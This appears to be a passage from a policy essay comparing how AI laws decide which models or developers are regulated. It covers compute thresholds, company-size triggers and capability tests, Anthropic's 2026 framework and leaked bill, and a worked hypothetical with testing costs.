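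A law can also apply its triggers in sequence, requiring developers to test models above a compute threshold and basing the required safeguards on the results. This is a "both" rule for safeguards, because a model needs them only if it exceeds the compute threshold and scores high enough on the tests. The law therefore misses every dangerous system below the compute threshold, however good the tests are.

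### Compute first, capability second

The case for applying a compute threshold before capability tests is mainly practical. Transformer argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. It proposes setting a threshold just above the compute of existing models and testing everything above it for skills such as hacking and bioweapon design. The government would restrict a model only if the tests found a danger. If they found none, it could raise the threshold for the next generation.

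This plan assumes that new dangers appear first in the models trained with the most compute. That was reasonable in 2024, but Anthropic has since advanced the frontier with models below the American threshold. Raising the threshold after a test finds no danger is also risky, because a better scaffold could make the newly exempt models dangerous.

Transformer suggests that a law could also count reinforcement learning or even inference compute. The American states already count reinforcement learning. Inference compute would be much harder to use, because customers choose how much to use after release, so the same model could exceed the threshold for some customers but not others.

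Heim and Koessler would let regulators require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers can drop them if they prove unnecessary. These precautions would cover a new model during the weeks before its test results arrive. They also suggest considering user numbers alongside compute to identify the most widely used models. They think such additional metrics matter more as training compute becomes a worse guide to risk.

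Applying the triggers in sequence also addresses an incentive problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan identify. If a dangerous test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for danger. When the duty to test depends on compute, a company above the threshold gains nothing by staying ignorant, but an integrator below it still has a reason not to look.

The second step needs working tests and competent evaluators, and proposals often leave these for later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposed federal framework for describing how federal law would override state law in much more detail than it describes measurement methods, threshold definitions or assessors. Without those parts, a sequence can do little more than a compute trigger.

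Brundage and colleagues suggest another way to combine triggers when deciding which companies need an audit. A law could set one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks, and meeting any one of them would be enough to require an audit. A system trained on specialised data might be dangerous in one field but do poorly on general benchmarks, so a general threshold would miss it. The same approach would suit a composite system built for one purpose, such as hacking, especially because the paper's definition of frontier AI includes systems as well as models.

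Each additional threshold, like each extra setup, also adds another chance of a false alarm. Four independent tests that each wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless systems would together flag about 19 per cent.

### Company size

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer an entity trigger. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer this text as an illustration and say legislators could change the amount, count only spending on computing, or combine several tests. They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold because the leading companies change more slowly than their models.

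Duties on the company help with composite systems mainly because they can cover everything the company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's knowledge. A law that required each model to be assessed separately might miss this risk, whereas a duty on the company could require it to consider the two together. The same duty would cover hundreds of small models running in parallel.

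Regulating the company would also avoid disputes over whether a new scaffold creates a new model. The company could report regularly on dangerous capabilities in any of its models or systems, and report major changes in between. Financial law often works this way, because a bank's changing practices can quickly make a safe product risky. Drug regulation, by contrast, usually begins with the individual product, which changes little after the manufacturer ships it.

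A company might split its spending among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold. Courts and regulators already have tests for companies under common control, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such evasion to be obvious in an industry with so few leading developers. They see a more serious objection in the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to this, but they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure.

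The sample text would also miss some composite systems built by very large companies. It counts only spending on activities intended to develop or train advanced models, so a company that spent $1 billion on scaffolds for rented models might not be covered. Legislators could also count spending on scaffolds and inference, but even then few small integrators would come near the threshold.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a working group convened by Governor Newsom published in June 2025, was more sceptical of company size. The group advised legislators to choose thresholds that fit the aim of each rule and to keep them adaptable. It considered compute the best of the cost-based measures, but thought it should be combined with other measures for most purposes. It thought general thresholds based on a developer's characteristics were mostly undesirable. To the group, risk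 evaluations and observed impact seemed more promising, although both are difficult to apply.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because a law can have more than one aim. Revenue indicates whether a company can pay for an audit, and research spending indicates whether it is likely to be working at the frontier, but neither measures what a particular agent can do. A $1 billion spending threshold would cover an efficient model from one of the largest developers, regardless of the model's training compute. But a firm that spent only a few million dollars on training, as Magic did for its larger run, could produce a capable model without coming near that threshold.

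### Anthropic's proposal and the objections to it

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a trigger based on both compute and company size. It would cover a developer that meets two conditions:

- it develops models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

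The trigger thus has two conditions, both required, and a developer can meet the size condition through either revenue or research spending, so one with no revenue can still qualify. The compute threshold is one-tenth of that in the American state laws. The rules would apply directly to Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out.

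The trigger determines which developers are covered, but some of their duties depend on capability. At least every six months, a covered developer would publish a risk report on all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It would also publish a system card, which describes a model's tests and capabilities, when a covered model is materially more capable in a risk area than the developer's earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards. A government agency might eventually be able to block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

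Anthropic acknowledges that developers may come to need less compute to train dangerous models, and says a capability threshold may then make sense. It also wants a government agency to review the criteria for covered developers at least once a year. These provisions might eventually extend the law to small developers and integrators, but the initial trigger would exclude a small company's agent, however dangerous.

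In October, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the draft's scope. In a post partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he questioned whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups.

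The framework's size condition greatly weakens his objection, because a start-up with $20 million in AI revenue and $100 million in research spending would be exempt even if it carried out a 10^25 training run. His warning would be persuasive if the bill used the compute threshold alone, since a well-funded start-up could afford such a run. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for one cost about $7 million in 2024.

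The rule could still eventually become little more than a company-size trigger. As computing gets cheaper, many established software companies may be able to train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and the compute condition would then exclude hardly any of them. The rule could cover a software company with $600 million in AI revenue that was far from the frontier. An annual review could correct this by raising the compute threshold, although that would also exempt efficient models that need less training compute. Legislators could instead raise the revenue threshold or impose heavier duties only after a capability test.

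Safety advocates mostly objected to other parts of the bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that outside evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. A capability-based trigger would be unreliable under those rules, since a company could look for a lenient evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has said it will revise the bill.

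Hashim reports that the bill would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Those laws require transparency reports from every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue. If a federal law with the framework's size condition replaced them, a small developer of such a model would lose its state duties without gaining federal ones, even if the federal compute threshold were ten times lower.

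### A worked population

A hypothetical example shows how much these rules can differ. Suppose a regulator knows of 1,000 AI systems, of which 20 are dangerous. Twelve of the dangerous systems are models above the compute threshold, three are efficient models below it, and five are composite systems that contain no model above it. Large developers built two of the composite systems, and other companies built three.

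The number of tests also depends on the harmless systems, which the following table includes. All the numbers are assumptions.

| Group | All systems | Dangerous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers' models above the compute threshold | 50 | 10 |
| Smaller developers' models above it | 10 | 2 |
| Large developers' models below it | 60 | 2 |
| Smaller developers' models below it | 380 | 1 |
| Large developers' composite systems | 40 | 2 |
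| Other companies' composite systems | 460 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 |

In the next table, a size trigger covers every system a large developer offers, including its composites. A system counts as caught if the heavy duties apply to it. The tests are assumed to be perfect and to examine each system in the form its users receive. The fourth column counts only the tests needed to decide where the heavy duties apply, though a law could require further tests as one of those duties.

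| Scheme | Caught | Missed | Tests needed | Harmless systems with heavy duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 12 | 8 | 0 | 48 |
| Size alone | 14 | 6 | 0 | 136 |
| Both compute and size | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Either compute or size | 16 | 4 | 0 | 144 |
| Compute selects, capability decides | 12 | 8 | 60 | 0 |
| Size selects, capability decides | 14 | 6 | 150 | 0 |
| Either compute or size selects, capability decides | 16 | 4 | 160 | 0 |
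| Either compute or capability | 20 | 0 | 940 | 48 |
| Capability alone | 20 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The compute trigger covers 60 systems and the size trigger 150, but 50 systems meet both conditions. An "either" rule therefore covers

60 + 150 − 50 = 160

systems. Adding size to compute in this way catches four more dangerous systems, while requiring both conditions loses two of the twelve that compute would have caught alone.

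Applying a capability test only to systems above the compute threshold catches the same dangerous systems as the threshold alone. Its only effect is to relieve 48 harmless models of heavy duties. A rule that covers systems meeting either the compute or the capability trigger catches every dangerous system, but only because the table assumes that someone tests all 940 systems below the compute threshold. If the law didn't require those tests, the rule would catch only the twelve dangerous systems above the threshold.

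Anthropic's proposal doesn't exactly fit the "both compute and size" row, which applies the conditions to each system. The proposal applies them to the developer, which must then cover its other models in its risk reports too. If every large developer in the population had at least one model above the threshold, those reports would also have to cover the two dangerous efficient models. The total would rise from 10 to 12, or to 14 if the reports fully covered composite products. The legislator can therefore widen a "both" rule considerably without changing either threshold.

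The results also depend on who builds future dangerous systems and how much training compute they use. Suppose developers replace half of the twelve dangerous models above the compute threshold with equally dangerous models below it, and five of those six come from large developers. A compute trigger alone would then catch only six dangerous systems. A size trigger alone would still catch 14, and a rule that accepts either trigger would catch 15. But if smaller companies built another 20 dangerous composites from models below the threshold, neither trigger would catch any of the new ones. A size trigger therefore works well if the same few companies learn to train more efficiently, but not if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller companies.

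### The cost of reaching the remaining composites

Testing the 60 models above the compute threshold would cost $9 million, based on the earlier estimate of $150,000 per full evaluation. It would find 12 dangerous models, at a cost of $750,000 per dangerous model found. Testing the other 100 systems from large developers would cost $15 million and find four more, two of them composites, at a cost of $3.75 million per dangerous system found.

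The four remaining dangerous systems are one efficient model from a smaller developer and three composites from other companies. To find all four, evaluators would have to test 840 systems for $126 million, or $31.5 million per dangerous system. To find only the three composites, they would have to test 460 systems for $69 million, or $23 million per composite. Universal testing may still be a good investment, because a catastrophe could cost far more, but the expense helps explain why legislators start with compute or size.

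Imperfect tests would make this last step less attractive. Suppose the tests detect 90 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among the 160 systems selected by compute or company size, they would on average detect about 14 dangerous systems and raise one or two false alarms. Among the other 840, they would detect three or four dangerous systems and raise about eight false alarms. A law that required testing every system would therefore need a good way to confirm results for small companies, many of which could not afford a lengthy dispute.

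Testing only agents that can run commands and work unsupervised for hours could narrow the search. Suppose 150 of the 460 composites qualify, including all three dangerous ones. Full tests of those 150 would cost $22.5 million, or $7.5 million for each dangerous system. The rule would be simple enough for builders to apply themselves, but it would miss a dangerous system that worked in short sessions or needed a person to approve each command.

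A cheap first test could reduce the cost further. Giving all 460 composites a $500 test would cost $230,000, and full tests of the best-scoring tenth would cost another $6.9 million. If two of the three dangerous systems were in that tenth, the regulator would pay about $3.6 million for each one found, slightly less than it would pay to find one among the large developers' other products. But the cheap test has a small token budget and might miss all three, in which case the full tests would find no dangerous systems.

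The problem is smaller if some of the composites use strong rented models. If, contrary to the original assumption, two of the three ran on models above the compute threshold, tests of those models with a large enough safety margin could trigger duties for the models' developers without any test of the finished agents.

The regulator would then have to find only one composite, built entirely from models below the threshold. A similar system built at home for private use would not be among the regulator's 1,000 systems, so even testing all of them would miss it.
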